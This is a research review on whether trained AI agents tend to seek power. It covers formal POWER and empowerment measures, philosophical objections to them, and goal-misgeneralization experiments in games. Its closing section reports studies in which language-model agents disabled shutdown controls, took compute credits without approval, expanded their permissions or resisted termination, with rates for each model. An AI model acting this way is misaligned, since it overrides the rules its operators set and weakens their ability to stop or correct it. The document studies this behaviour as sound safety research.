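Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, keep the training reward fixed and vary only the goal the policy could have learned from it. They assume that the policy learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the policy's behaviour in training is optimal. For example, if the lamp never left the study during training, both "go to the study" and "go to the lamp" belong to this set. They then assume that the learned goal is a uniform random draw from the set.

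They place the trained agent in a state that it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to states that are also new to it. No reward is negative. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward of some other states again and again. If one of these is a room where a robot can stay, one step away, the discounted number of visits at γ = 0.9 is

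V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The proof again swaps the rewards of shutdown and the room. If shutdown is optimal before the swap, its reward must be at least V times the room's, and therefore higher. After the swap, the room has that higher reward and the robot can collect it repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer optimal. Neither state appeared in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is also in the training-compatible set.

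If there are n such rooms, there are n different swaps. By Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals, ignoring ties. With nine rooms, that is 90 per cent. A room counts if V is above 1. At γ = 0.9, this includes any room the robot can reach within 22 steps and stay in. More rooms count for more patient agents.

The probability that shutdown is optimal depends heavily on whether the agent collects its reward once or forever. If the agent collects it once, with one room and independent uniform rewards, shutdown is optimal only if its reward is at least ten times the room's, which has a probability of 5 per cent. In Turner and colleagues' models, the agent keeps collecting a terminal state's reward forever, which would make shutdown optimal half the time.

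Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. The proof also seems to need the agent to be unable to reach the new situation from those states. If the robot could have reached the new room during training but never went there, a goal that gives the room a high reward would make its training behaviour suboptimal. That goal would not belong to the set, so the swap might not be allowed.

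If the new states are completely separate from the old ones, training doesn't constrain their rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, a uniform draw from the set then gives each new state an independent uniform reward, so the agent is as likely to avoid shutdown as one whose goal was random from the start. This result is much like the earlier ones about independent rewards, applied to a part of the world that training didn't cover.

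### Turner's objection and Krakovna's reply

In an online discussion of this result, Turner objected that researchers already know that trained policies don't fit the assumption in at least some standard reinforcement learning settings. His example was a maze-solving network that kept heading for cheese and for the corner where the cheese used to be. A goal drawn at random from the training-compatible set would hardly ever produce this behaviour, because it could just as well reward any other square of a new maze. Turner thought it more likely that a policy develops motivations related to the obvious correlates of its past reinforcement.

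The paper's title takes two terms from Rohin Shah. A notion of "objective" is probable if there is a good argument that the systems people build will have such an objective. It is predictive if knowing that a system has such an objective, together with its behaviour in training, lets us predict important parts of its behaviour elsewhere. Turner accepted that power-seeking is predictive under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, but denied that these assumptions make it probable. He still thought power-seeking itself was reasonably likely.

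Turner also doubted that networks contain a reward function that they maximise. Another participant replied that they don't need to, because a policy can be optimal for a reward function that the network doesn't contain. Turner answered that one can nearly always find a reward function that fits some behaviour after observing it. He wanted a hypothesis that assigns a high probability to the behaviour in advance.

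Krakovna agreed that the training-compatible set doesn't generally predict how a network will behave in a very different situation, but argued that one could still predict a tendency to seek power. She expected some power-seeking even if policies develop the motivations Turner described, because power correlates with many of the signals that reinforced the policy. She also said she intended the result for standard reinforcement learning, not for language models.

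Her reply is plausible, but it has a different basis from the theorem. It depends on whether positions with many options tended to lead to reward during training, rather than on the number of unseen states where the agent could settle. Researchers could check whether such positions tended to lead to reward by looking at the training tasks.

### Philosophers' objections

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis: that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue those means. As an example, Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others.

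A defender of the theorems can reply that these scruples belong in the reward function. An agent that optimises its complete goal does whatever is best for that goal, so there is no gap between the two claims. But then the choice of distribution over goals becomes more important, because if training tends to produce goals with scruples, it matters little that robbery would be optimal for most goals without them.

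Thorstad also questions what we can learn about a particular agent by counting permutations. The agent acts on its own goal, so what would be best under a permuted goal doesn't affect its choices. The count is relevant only if the agent's designers could easily have given it a permuted goal by mistake, which needs a separate argument. He imagines an agent that can help an old woman, insult her, mug her or murder her. If the four acts differ in moral value, three quarters of the permutations rank one of the harmful acts first, but this is no reason to expect harm from an agent with moderate moral understanding and motivation.

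Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by permuting only the rewards that training leaves undetermined. This works only to the extent that training does leave them undetermined, and an agent that learned to help people in thousands of different settings may well help them in a new one.

Thorstad's Dreamland problem is an objection to counting states. In it, engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 900 states where the agent can stay and the rest of the world has 100. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, a very patient agent prefers Dreamland nine times out of ten.

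Turner and colleagues can no longer rely on counting states if they say that a real agent would treat Dreamland much like ordinary shutdown. But if they accept that most agents would go there, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Turner's argument against inventing extra states doesn't help, because engineers could actually build Dreamland. A better reply is that training doesn't produce the random goals that would lead agents to Dreamland. If no training task rewards counting sheep, Dreamland has no POWER under those tasks, however large it is.

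In the later paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) considers whether learned goals are likely to go badly wrong. He argues that the known examples of this mostly involve very simple systems, and that broader training leaves less room for such errors. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would hoard keys in a game that rewards opening chests, it explained why this would be a mistake. This answer is good evidence that the model can work out the intended goal, but much weaker evidence about its learned goal, which is what it would pursue when acting.

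In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow studies agents with randomly selected desires and finds that they tend to make choices that leave less to chance and preserve their present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving options, but argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. He agrees that the existing theorems assume too much about goals and environments, including that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. He instead considers agents that maximise expected utility in a finite decision tree. To represent ignorance of an agent's goal, he draws its utility function from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no utility function in advance.

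Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that we can't use it to rank every pair of options without knowing something about the agent's final goals. In the earlier choice between three uncertain outcomes and two certain ones, for example, the better option depended on the reward distribution.

Tarsney argues that power is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An option that let the agent bring about any outcome would be at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent's final goal. Most choices a policy faces in training offer no option like this, so predicting them requires more information about the policy's goals.

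### POWER under the training tasks

Thorstad objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about a system's designers. Designers usually know which tasks they chose for training and how often they used each one, so one remedy is to use those tasks, weighted by frequency, as the reward distribution. POWER then measures how useful a state is for those tasks rather than for goals in general.

Suppose a robot in a hall can enter room 1 or room 2 and can't come back. From room 1 it can reach final outcome A, B or C, and from room 2 it can reach D, E, F or G. In each training run, engineers give a reward of 1 per step for a single outcome. They choose A, B and D equally often and never choose the other four.

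| Measure | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.58 bits | 2 bits |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| POWER, training tasks | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Empowerment and POWER under uniform rewards are higher for room 2 because it has more exits. But room 1 gives access to the rewarded outcome in two thirds of the training runs, and room 2 in only one third. Closing the exit to C would reduce room 1's scores in the first two rows to 1 bit and 2/3, but wouldn't change its score in the last row. Adding a hundred exits to room 2 wouldn't change the last row either, unless engineers started to reward one of the new outcomes.

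The ranking depends on the mix of tasks. If engineers rewarded D in half of the runs and A and B in a quarter each, the two rooms would tie at 1/2. If they rewarded D in more than half, room 2 would score higher.

The behaviour that the score predicts also depends on when the robot finds out its task. Suppose a sign shows which outcome has the reward. If the sign is in the hall, the best policy enters room 1 in two thirds of the runs, enters room 2 in the rest and always gets the reward. If each room has its own sign and the hall has none, the best policy always enters room 1 and gets the reward two thirds of the time. If there is no sign, the best the robot can do is succeed in a third of the runs, whether it heads for A, B or D, so it has no reason to prefer room 1.

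POWER matches the case with signs in the rooms because it assumes that the agent knows its goal once it is in the state. If the robot never discovers the exit to B, room 1 is useful in only a third of the runs and the rooms tie. Only suboptimal POWER would reflect this tie.

These predictions are about what a policy does in training. They don't yet cover the goal it learns, because a robot that enters room 1 only to get to A or B may not care about the room itself.

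### When a means becomes an end

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann propose a connection between POWER and the goals a policy learns. If a state is useful for many training tasks, training repeatedly reinforces the behaviour that leads there, and the policy may come to value the state for its own sake. Thorstad mentions an agent that needed keys to open chests in a game. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

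On this hypothesis, the robot would come to value room 1. It would still go there if the sign were blank after training, even though room 2 has more exits. A robot that valued options in general would choose room 2.

The training-compatible goal set can show how much we must assume for this hypothesis to hold. Suppose the sign is in the hall, and the learned goal gives the robot a value of 1 for reaching the outcome on the sign, plus w for entering room 1. When the sign shows D, the robot can get 1 in room 2 or w in room 1, so its training behaviour is optimal only if w is at most 1. When the sign shows A or B, it can get 1 + w in room 1 or nothing in room 2, so w must be at least −1.

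Every value of w from −1 to 1 is therefore compatible with training, including negative values, which would make the robot avoid room 1 when the sign is blank. We can't infer which value the robot has learned from its behaviour in training, so the hypothesis holds only if the learning process itself favours positive values.

One reason the robot might favour room 1 is that it gets a reward there twice as often as in room 2. This would matter if each rewarded visit slightly strengthened the robot's attraction to the room. But a learning process that tracks the average reward per visit would not favour room 1, because a robot that reads the sign in the hall always gets the reward, whichever room it enters.

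If the signs are only in the rooms, the averages do differ. Visits to room 1 lead to a reward two thirds of the time, and occasional exploratory visits to room 2 lead to one a third of the time. These averages equal the two rooms' POWER under the training tasks. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible when a policy has to reach a useful position before its observations reveal the task.

The strength of the preference matters too. A robot that always went to room 1 would miss the reward in a third of the runs, so further training would push it towards following the sign. Training would not push a robot with a w of 0.3 to change, because this preference never makes it miss a reward. The robot would still enter room 2 whenever the sign showed D, and probably also if the sign showed G for the first time. Its preference for room 1 would affect its choice only when nothing elsewhere was worth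 more than 0.3.

A robot can also prefer room 1 without preferring power. If it trains in a single building, it may learn to value a blue door or the left side of the hall. To learn to value useful positions in general, it would probably have to train in many buildings where the useful room looked different each time. The useful rooms would then share only their access to several outcomes that engineers often rewarded. Even a robot that had learned to value this access might ignore a room with a hundred exits if none of them led to anything like its training tasks.

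## Can empowerment predict the goals a trained policy learns?

Empowerment depends on the environment and the robot's body but not on what engineers reward. In the two-room example, it was therefore higher in the room with more exits, although training rarely rewarded anything there. Empowerment can predict a learned goal only if something about training connects the two. If engineers include empowerment in the training objective, they are trying to instil it as a goal, and the policy may or may not learn it. If they leave it out, anyone who predicts that the policy will seek control has to explain why training would produce that goal.

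### Empowerment as the training reward

Suppose engineers give the robot in the four-room house a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the cupboard. At every step, they also add a bonus of β for each bit of one-step empowerment in the room it occupies. The robot then receives 1 per step in the cupboard and β per step in the kitchen or the study, which have one bit each. The optimal policy turns left from the hall if β is below 1 and right if β is above 1.

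Like any other reward, an empowerment bonus doesn't determine which goal the robot learns. In an empty square room, the cells near the centre have the highest empowerment because the walls block some moves from the other cells. A policy trained only in such rooms can earn the whole bonus by learning to head for the centre. If a new room has a corner door to a large garden, long-horizon empowerment may be higher by the door, but a policy that learned to head for the centre will still go there.

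The controllers that Jung and colleagues tested don't have this problem, because they calculate the empowerment of each possible next state whenever they act. An observer who knows that an agent has such a controller can use empowerment to predict its behaviour, as far as the agent's model of the world is accurate.

Even an agent that faithfully maximises empowerment can do something useless. Jacob Cannell (2022), in the blog post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, gives the example of a text world with a command that echoes whatever the agent types. The command gives the agent nearly complete control over what it reads next. Measuring the agent's influence on the state of the world instead of on its sensor largely avoids this problem. Channel capacity also counts messages that the agent could send but would never find, such as a string of characters that would give it control of billions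 of dollars in cryptocurrency.

### Bonuses where rewards are rare

Researchers have also added empowerment to a task reward to help agents explore. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) trained agents in grid worlds that give a single reward at the end of a task. One agent received only this reward. A "curious" agent also received a bonus for sensor readings that a neural network reconstructed poorly, a sign that they were new. The empowerment agent had two networks that predicted the next reading, only one of which received the agent's latest action. Its bonus was how much knowing the action improved the prediction.

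The table shows the average number of time steps, over ten runs, before each agent first solved its task reliably. A run that never succeeded counts as 10 million steps.

| Task | No bonus | Curiosity bonus | Empowerment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms with closed doors | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Find a key and open a locked door | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
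| Fetch a key and then a ball from side rooms | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

Both bonuses helped a lot in the first task. In the second task, none of the differences was statistically significant. In the third, the empowerment agent was fastest, but its lead over the agent without a bonus was only just significant (p = 0.041).

These results show how quickly the agents learned, but not whether they still sought control when it no longer helped. The bonus also differs slightly from empowerment because it depends on the actions the agent actually takes.

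### Why learning might produce a drive for control

Natural selection acts on whether an animal survives and reproduces, which gives little guidance about any single action. Klyubin and colleagues conjecture that a local measure such as empowerment may speed up evolution by smoothing the fitness landscape, so that small changes to an animal tend to cause small changes in its success instead of all-or-nothing ones.

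Salge and colleagues later restated the conjecture as the hypothesis that evolved organisms "in absence of specific goals behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment". Trained policies usually have a task, so the hypothesis, taken literally, applies to them only where the task leaves several actions equally good.

Cannell argues that any learner with a distant goal needs a substitute for it. By his estimate, about 100 billion neural clock cycles pass between a human's birth and reproduction (32 years at 100 cycles per second), and no brain could plan over that many steps. The substitute must be something that the learner can assess now and that helps with nearly any long-term goal, and Cannell identifies it as empowerment. He traces curiosity, the desire for status and much of what people call fun to empowerment, with sexual attraction as the main exception.

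In a comment on Cannell's post, Steven Byrnes pointed out that this could mean two things. The genome might make people want empowerment, and so learn to seek status as a means to it. Or it might make people want status directly, because status tended to give their ancestors more control and therefore more descendants. Byrnes found only the second version plausible, since people and animals do things out of curiosity or for fun long before they could know that doing so increases their empowerment.

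The two continued the debate under Byrnes's post *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). Byrnes wrote that empowerment-increasing behaviour could come from an innate drive for that behaviour, learning from experience, or deliberate reasoning. He attributed play-fighting to an innate drive because its benefits may come years later, too late for animals to discover them by trial and error, and because rats without a cerebral cortex still play.

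He also doubted that a young animal could use a general calculation to work out what is empowering. Lock picks may be useful in a city but a burden on a mountain, so their value depends on where their owner will be later. Newborn bats constantly flap their arms and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age.

Cannell answered that an animal estimates empowerment from what it currently knows, so it doesn't need to foresee what will happen later in the day. He argued that the same general drive to control one's limbs would make a bat flap and a baby flail because their arms are built differently. He thought empowerment was a proxy for exactly the kind of benefits that come years later. He accepted that some skills are partly innate and that evolution produced various approximations to empowerment, not the exact quantity.

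Cannell's answer explains how one drive could produce different behaviour in different bodies, but it doesn't show that the drive exists. Separate drives for flapping, play and status would produce much the same behaviour in an animal's usual surroundings. The two accounts imply different behaviour when status reduces someone's options, as with a prestigious post they can never leave. A drive for status would lead them to accept the post, while a general drive for control would give them a reason to refuse it.

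Cannell and Byrnes disagree less about trained policies. Cannell expects empowerment to be part of a system's core utility function from the start, because it is so useful to learners in complex environments. He told Byrnes that he was not predicting that a system would learn to want empowerment from some other reward. His prediction is therefore largely about what designers will build. It also fits the analogy with evolution, which selected the drives that animals learn from, though engineers usually write a policy's reward function themselves. If they leave empowerment out, Byrnes's alternatives are still possible, and the policy may come to value only the particular things that led to reward.

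### Evidence from human play

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) examined what people do when a game gives them no external reward. They analysed 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, who start with earth, fire, water and air and combine two elements at a time, such as fire and earth to make lava. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, and there are 720 elements to find. The average player tried 158 combinations and ended with 51 elements.

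In this study, an element's empowerment is the number of different elements it can help make. For example, "human" leads to 83 others and "alien" to one. This measure looks only one step ahead and is not a channel capacity. It also depends on recipes that the players don't know. To approximate the players' guesses, Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks on word meanings and part of the recipe list. The networks predicted whether a combination would work and what it would make.

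The researchers then compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have chosen. Estimated empowerment predicted the choice with a regression coefficient of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for rarely used elements. Players were also more likely to continue after discovering empowering elements.

However, a player who only wanted combinations to work would also tend to choose empowering ones, because a failed combination has no empowerment. When Brändle and colleagues compared only pairs of combinations that both worked or both failed, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. This coefficient is based on the true recipes instead of the networks' guesses, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.38. It is statistically significant, but it suggests that the part of the effect specific to empowerment may be small.

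Players' knowledge also mattered. The coefficient was 0.30 for 97 paid participants in a smaller version of the game, and −0.05 for another 98 people whose version had the same recipes but scrambled pictures and meaningless names. The second group may have wanted empowering elements just as much, but they had no way to recognise them.

Even a large coefficient wouldn't show that people value control for its own sake, because someone who wants to complete the collection has a good reason to make versatile elements first. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that players may have set themselves goals, such as making a particular item, which could also explain some of their choices.

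### Evidence from children's causal learning

Gopnik argues in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* that an agent that learns an accurate causal model necessarily gains empowerment, and that gaining empowerment improves its causal model. An agent that seeks only novelty may get stuck watching television static, which is always new but offers no empowerment because the agent's actions don't affect it.

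Gopnik reviews experiments in which a ribbon connected a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib. Babies as young as three months varied their kicks, and they kept kicking even once they were only glancing briefly at the mobile. In related studies, babies smiled and cooed when their own movements produced an effect but not when the same effect occurred independently. These results are good evidence that control itself can be rewarding, but weaker evidence for Gopnik's claim about causal models, which rests mainly on a conceptual argument. Learning doesn't change the channel's capacity under the original definition of empowerment, so the claim makes more sense for the control an agent can actually use.

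In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), children and adults chose between machines whose effects varied with the person's actions and machines whose effects varied at random. When participants had a goal, both groups preferred the controllable machines. For instance, 73 per cent of children and 80 per cent of adults chose the "size" machine when the task was to make things bigger. But when they chose what to play with, both groups shifted towards the random machine.

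If people maximise empowerment when they have no specific goals, their preference for control should be strongest during play. Curiosity may explain the shift, since a random machine takes longer to figure out. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, which compares children with adults, notes that past research has also found that children seek out uncertainty more than adults do.

### Is an empowered agent prepared for a later goal?

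Suppose a policy does learn to pursue empowerment and then receives a new goal. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studies agents that learn a set of skills, each of which is a policy, before they have any reward. As in the skill-based version of empowerment that Ji and colleagues use, training chooses the skills, and how often to use each one, to maximise the mutual information between the skill and the states the agent visits.

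Eysenbach and colleagues rescale each policy's visit distribution so its entries add up to 1. The distributions an agent can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and corners. For every reward function, some optimal policy lies at a corner, and every corner is optimal for some reward function. An agent would therefore need a skill at every corner to have an optimal policy for every reward function.

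Training for mutual information usually doesn't achieve this. The resulting skills lie at corners, so each is optimal for some goal. But they must also be equally far from their average, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Each added skill puts another condition on where the average can be, so except in special symmetrical cases there can be at most one skill per state. The number of corners, however, can grow exponentially with the number of states. With 20 states and two actions, there are at most 20 skills but up to about a million corners.

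Skills can also be missing in symmetrical cases. In the open museum, the robot chooses the east or west gallery and then the red or blue room, which makes four plans. Two skills, "east then red" and "west then blue", are enough to maximise the mutual information, because either the gallery or the room reveals which skill the robot is using. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a goal rewards the east gallery and the blue room equally. Each skill then earns half as much as "east then blue", which is not among the learned skills. A longer museum with ten such choices would have 1,024 plans, but two opposite skills would still maximise the mutual information.

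The average of the two skills is more useful than either skill alone. It gives equal time to the two galleries and equal time to the two rooms, so it is equally far from all four plans, including the missing ones. Eysenbach and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. An opponent chooses the reward function that is worst for the agent's starting distribution. The agent then pays a cost equal to the reward it fails to obtain, called regret, plus the KL distance that it moves from its start. The average of the skills minimises this worst-case cost:

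the minimum, over starting distributions, of the maximum, over reward functions, of (regret + distance moved) = the maximum of I(S; Z),

where S is the state and Z is the skill. In the open museum at γ = 0.5, both sides equal 0.5 bits.

The right-hand side rises with the agent's options, so an agent with more options may have to change its behavior more when it receives a goal. If a very patient robot can settle in any of eight rooms, its best starting distribution divides its time equally among them. That distribution is 3 bits away from the policy of always staying in the correct room.

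The adaptation step is also idealised. It directly changes how often the agent visits each state, as if the agent already knew which policy changes would achieve this. A real agent would have to learn that by exploring. Ji and colleagues later proved a bound for Gaussian rewards, which is somewhat reassuring about the average case.

An agent may have to give up some empowerment to pursue a goal. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani measure how much it can keep when its way of choosing actions must achieve at least a certain average return. Suppose the robot in the hall earns a reward if it is in the study after two presses. Without a goal, its two-step empowerment is 1.58 bits. This falls to 0.92 bits if the robot must succeed at least 80 per cent of the time, and to zero if it must always succeed. Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that staying empowered usually reduces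 reward but can help in the long run if goals change often and unexpectedly.

### Predictions without the training rewards

The same argument suggests when a trained policy might preserve its options. If engineers often changed the task during a training run, a policy that had just entered a dead end would lose rewards it could otherwise have earned. An observer who knew that the task changed often, but not which outcomes the engineers rewarded, could reasonably expect the policy to avoid dead ends. The observer could identify dead ends by their low empowerment, which can be calculated without a reward function.

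It is harder to predict which of several open routes a policy will take, or when it will use up its options. Cannell accepts that an agent that maximises only long-term empowerment would favour saving over spending. A policy with any other goal may eventually have to commit to one option, and its empowerment beforehand doesn't indicate which.

Suppose engineers train one robot to go to the cupboard and an identical robot to go to the study. Each room's empowerment is the same for both robots, so an observer who relies on empowerment alone will predict that both turn right. The first robot will probably turn left, and the observer could have predicted this by finding out what its engineers had rewarded.

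## What have trained policies been found to pursue?

Researchers can test what a policy has learned to pursue by changing its environment after training, so that goals that used to require the same behaviour now require different behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran several such tests in video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They found agents that kept their skills in the changed games but used them to pursue the wrong goal, a failure the paper calls goal misgeneralization.

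### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns the only reward, which is 10, and ends the game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result.

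Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable to test whether the agent had learned to run to the wall or to keep moving right. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it.

This result also showed a mismatch between two parts of the agent: the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible, but the actor carried on past that point. So even in a simple game, an agent may not have a single learned goal.

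A corridor of 21 cells shows what the measures would have predicted. Suppose an agent can step left, step right or stay put.

| | Middle of the corridor | Right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step empowerment | 4.39 bits | 3.46 bits |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards, γ near 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Power and empowerment are both lower at the end of the level because the agent can move in only one direction from there. If touching the coin ends the game, avoiding the coin would also keep both measures higher, yet in training the agent ran straight to it. The agent was drawn to the end of the level because it coincided with reward, not because it offered more control.

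As with the lamp and the study, POWER under the training tasks gives the right answer only if the modeller already knows which of the two goals the agent learned.

The remedy that worked is also hard to explain in terms of POWER. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. If we treat each coin position as a goal with rewards between 0 and 1, changing 2 per cent of the goals changes any state's POWER by at most 0.02. But the change meant that running to the end of the level no longer always earned the reward. In this case, whether training ever separated the coin from the end of the level mattered more than how useful each state was on average.

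An agent can learn to find coins anywhere in a level even if their random positions in training don't cover the whole level. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent learned to do this from training with coins only in the last fifth of each level.

### The corner of the maze

Langosco and colleagues got a similar result with an agent that looked for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

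One of these networks was trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. Turner used it as a counterexample to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption because it headed for both the cheese and the corner. He and others had examined it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The network has 3.5 million parameters and can move in four directions or do nothing.

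Neither POWER nor empowerment would be highest in the corner. A corner cell has at most two neighbours, so an agent there has at most 1.58 bits of one-step empowerment, compared with 2 bits at a junction of three corridors. As in the earlier maps, shortsighted agents have more POWER at junctions and farsighted agents have more in central cells.

In another version of the maze, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line. At test time the agent could go to a yellow gem or a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, leaving out those where the line was in the way. The gem gave the agent no more control than the line did. The agent's preference for colour over shape came from its network and training method, which neither measure takes into account.

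*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tests how well an agent's training history predicts what it does in unfamiliar situations. It trains agents to pursue one object, or two different objects in succession.

### The surplus keys

The keys-and-chests game better tests whether a means can become an end. The agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using up one for each chest it opens. It earns a reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

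The agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, though half of the keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it is carrying.

To see whether any of the measures accounts for this, suppose a robot is in a room with two keys and one closed chest. At each step it can pick up a key, open the chest if it has a key, or wait. The training goal gives a reward of 1 per step once the chest is open. The table shows the robot's position before it opens the chest.

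| Keys in hand | One-step empowerment | POWER, uniform rewards, γ near 0 | POWER, uniform rewards, γ near 1 | POWER, training goal, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

Picking up the first key increases empowerment and shortsighted POWER because the robot can now open the chest. Picking up the second key reduces both, because that key opens nothing and the robot can no longer choose whether to pick it up. Under uniform rewards, a farsighted robot loses POWER with each key it picks up, because it could have picked up the key later. Under the training goal, the first key is useful and the second makes no difference.

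So none of the measures explains why the agent collects the surplus key when we calculate them in the test room. POWER under the training goal shows why keys mattered in training. In a training room with one key and two chests, picking up the key also raises POWER from 0.9 to 1. To explain the surplus keys, we have to assume as well that the agent came to value keys based on their appearance rather than what they open. The agent's attempts to collect pictures of keys support this, because the pictures couldn't open anything.

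Langosco and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the preference, which is that collecting keys gives an agent more frequent signs of progress than opening chests does, and the two were correlated in training. This explanation doesn't involve power. A policy that pursued control would have left the surplus keys alone, and would have picked up a crowbar if it had learned that a crowbar opens chests.

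Training in mazes with many chests also does little to correct the preference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers an agent whose goal rewards keys as well as chests. In most levels with three keys and ten chests, the agent collects the keys earlier than it should but still goes on to the chests. In most levels with ten keys and three chests, it makes long detours. The same mistake can be more serious in systems that infer a person's goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment where mistaking the person's means for ends leads to very bad outcomes.

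### Shortcuts and shutdown in language models

The options of a language model that can run commands on a computer are much harder to list. Recent studies have mostly scored behaviour that looks like power-seeking, without calculating POWER or empowerment. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cost-control system is about to stop a training run. The model can save the run and request an extension, or it can disable the shutdown controls. In another, a team is short of cloud-computing credits, and the model can take some from another team without approval.

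The researchers ran each task in eight versions, three times per model, and scored the results mainly with programs that checked what had happened on the computer. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The versions were designed to show what made the shortcut attractive:

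| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut | 4 |
| As above, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rules are vague | 14 |
| Rules allow the shortcut | 17 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route is blocked | 37 |

This pattern fits POWER for the assigned task better than the more general measures. If a model's only goal is to finish the task, the shortcut adds little while the official route is open. When that route is blocked, the shortcut raises POWER from 0 to 1. Under POWER with independent rewards over all states of the computer, the shortcut would have some value in every version, even when it doesn't help with the task, because moving credits or disabling a control creates a new state. The same would be true under empowerment if the model could observe the change.

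But the models left the shortcut alone in 82 per cent of the runs with a blocked route, so most of them were not simply maximising task completion. Some may have followed the rules, and others may have failed to find a way around the block. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues audited the shortcut cases and confirmed that the shortcut served the task in 83 of them. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first. We would expect this from a model whose goal was to finish the task, though the researchers caution that behaviour does not reveal a model's underlying goals.

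In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for a wider range of behaviour. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them ten tasks in a row per run, 2,800 tasks in total. Another language model judged whether each model had gone beyond what the task required by acquiring resources, resisting termination, expanding its permissions or doing anything similar. After human checks, 40 cases remained, and the corrected rates ranged from 0 to 5.6 per cent per model. As a control, the researchers told one model to seek power, and the judge detected power-seeking in all 40 runs.

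A threat of termination did not make such behaviour more common. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks (1 per cent) when the only added pressure was a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed too few tests, and 14 of 700 (2 per cent) when there was no added pressure. With so few cases, the difference may be due to chance.

The individual cases are often ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.6 went back to failed tasks to get above the pass rate it needed to avoid termination, and its output stated this aim openly. A model aiming for a good score, or just correcting its mistakes, might have done the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, partly because it started later tasks before anyone had assigned them, guessing the instructions from the task names. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination rather than strategy.

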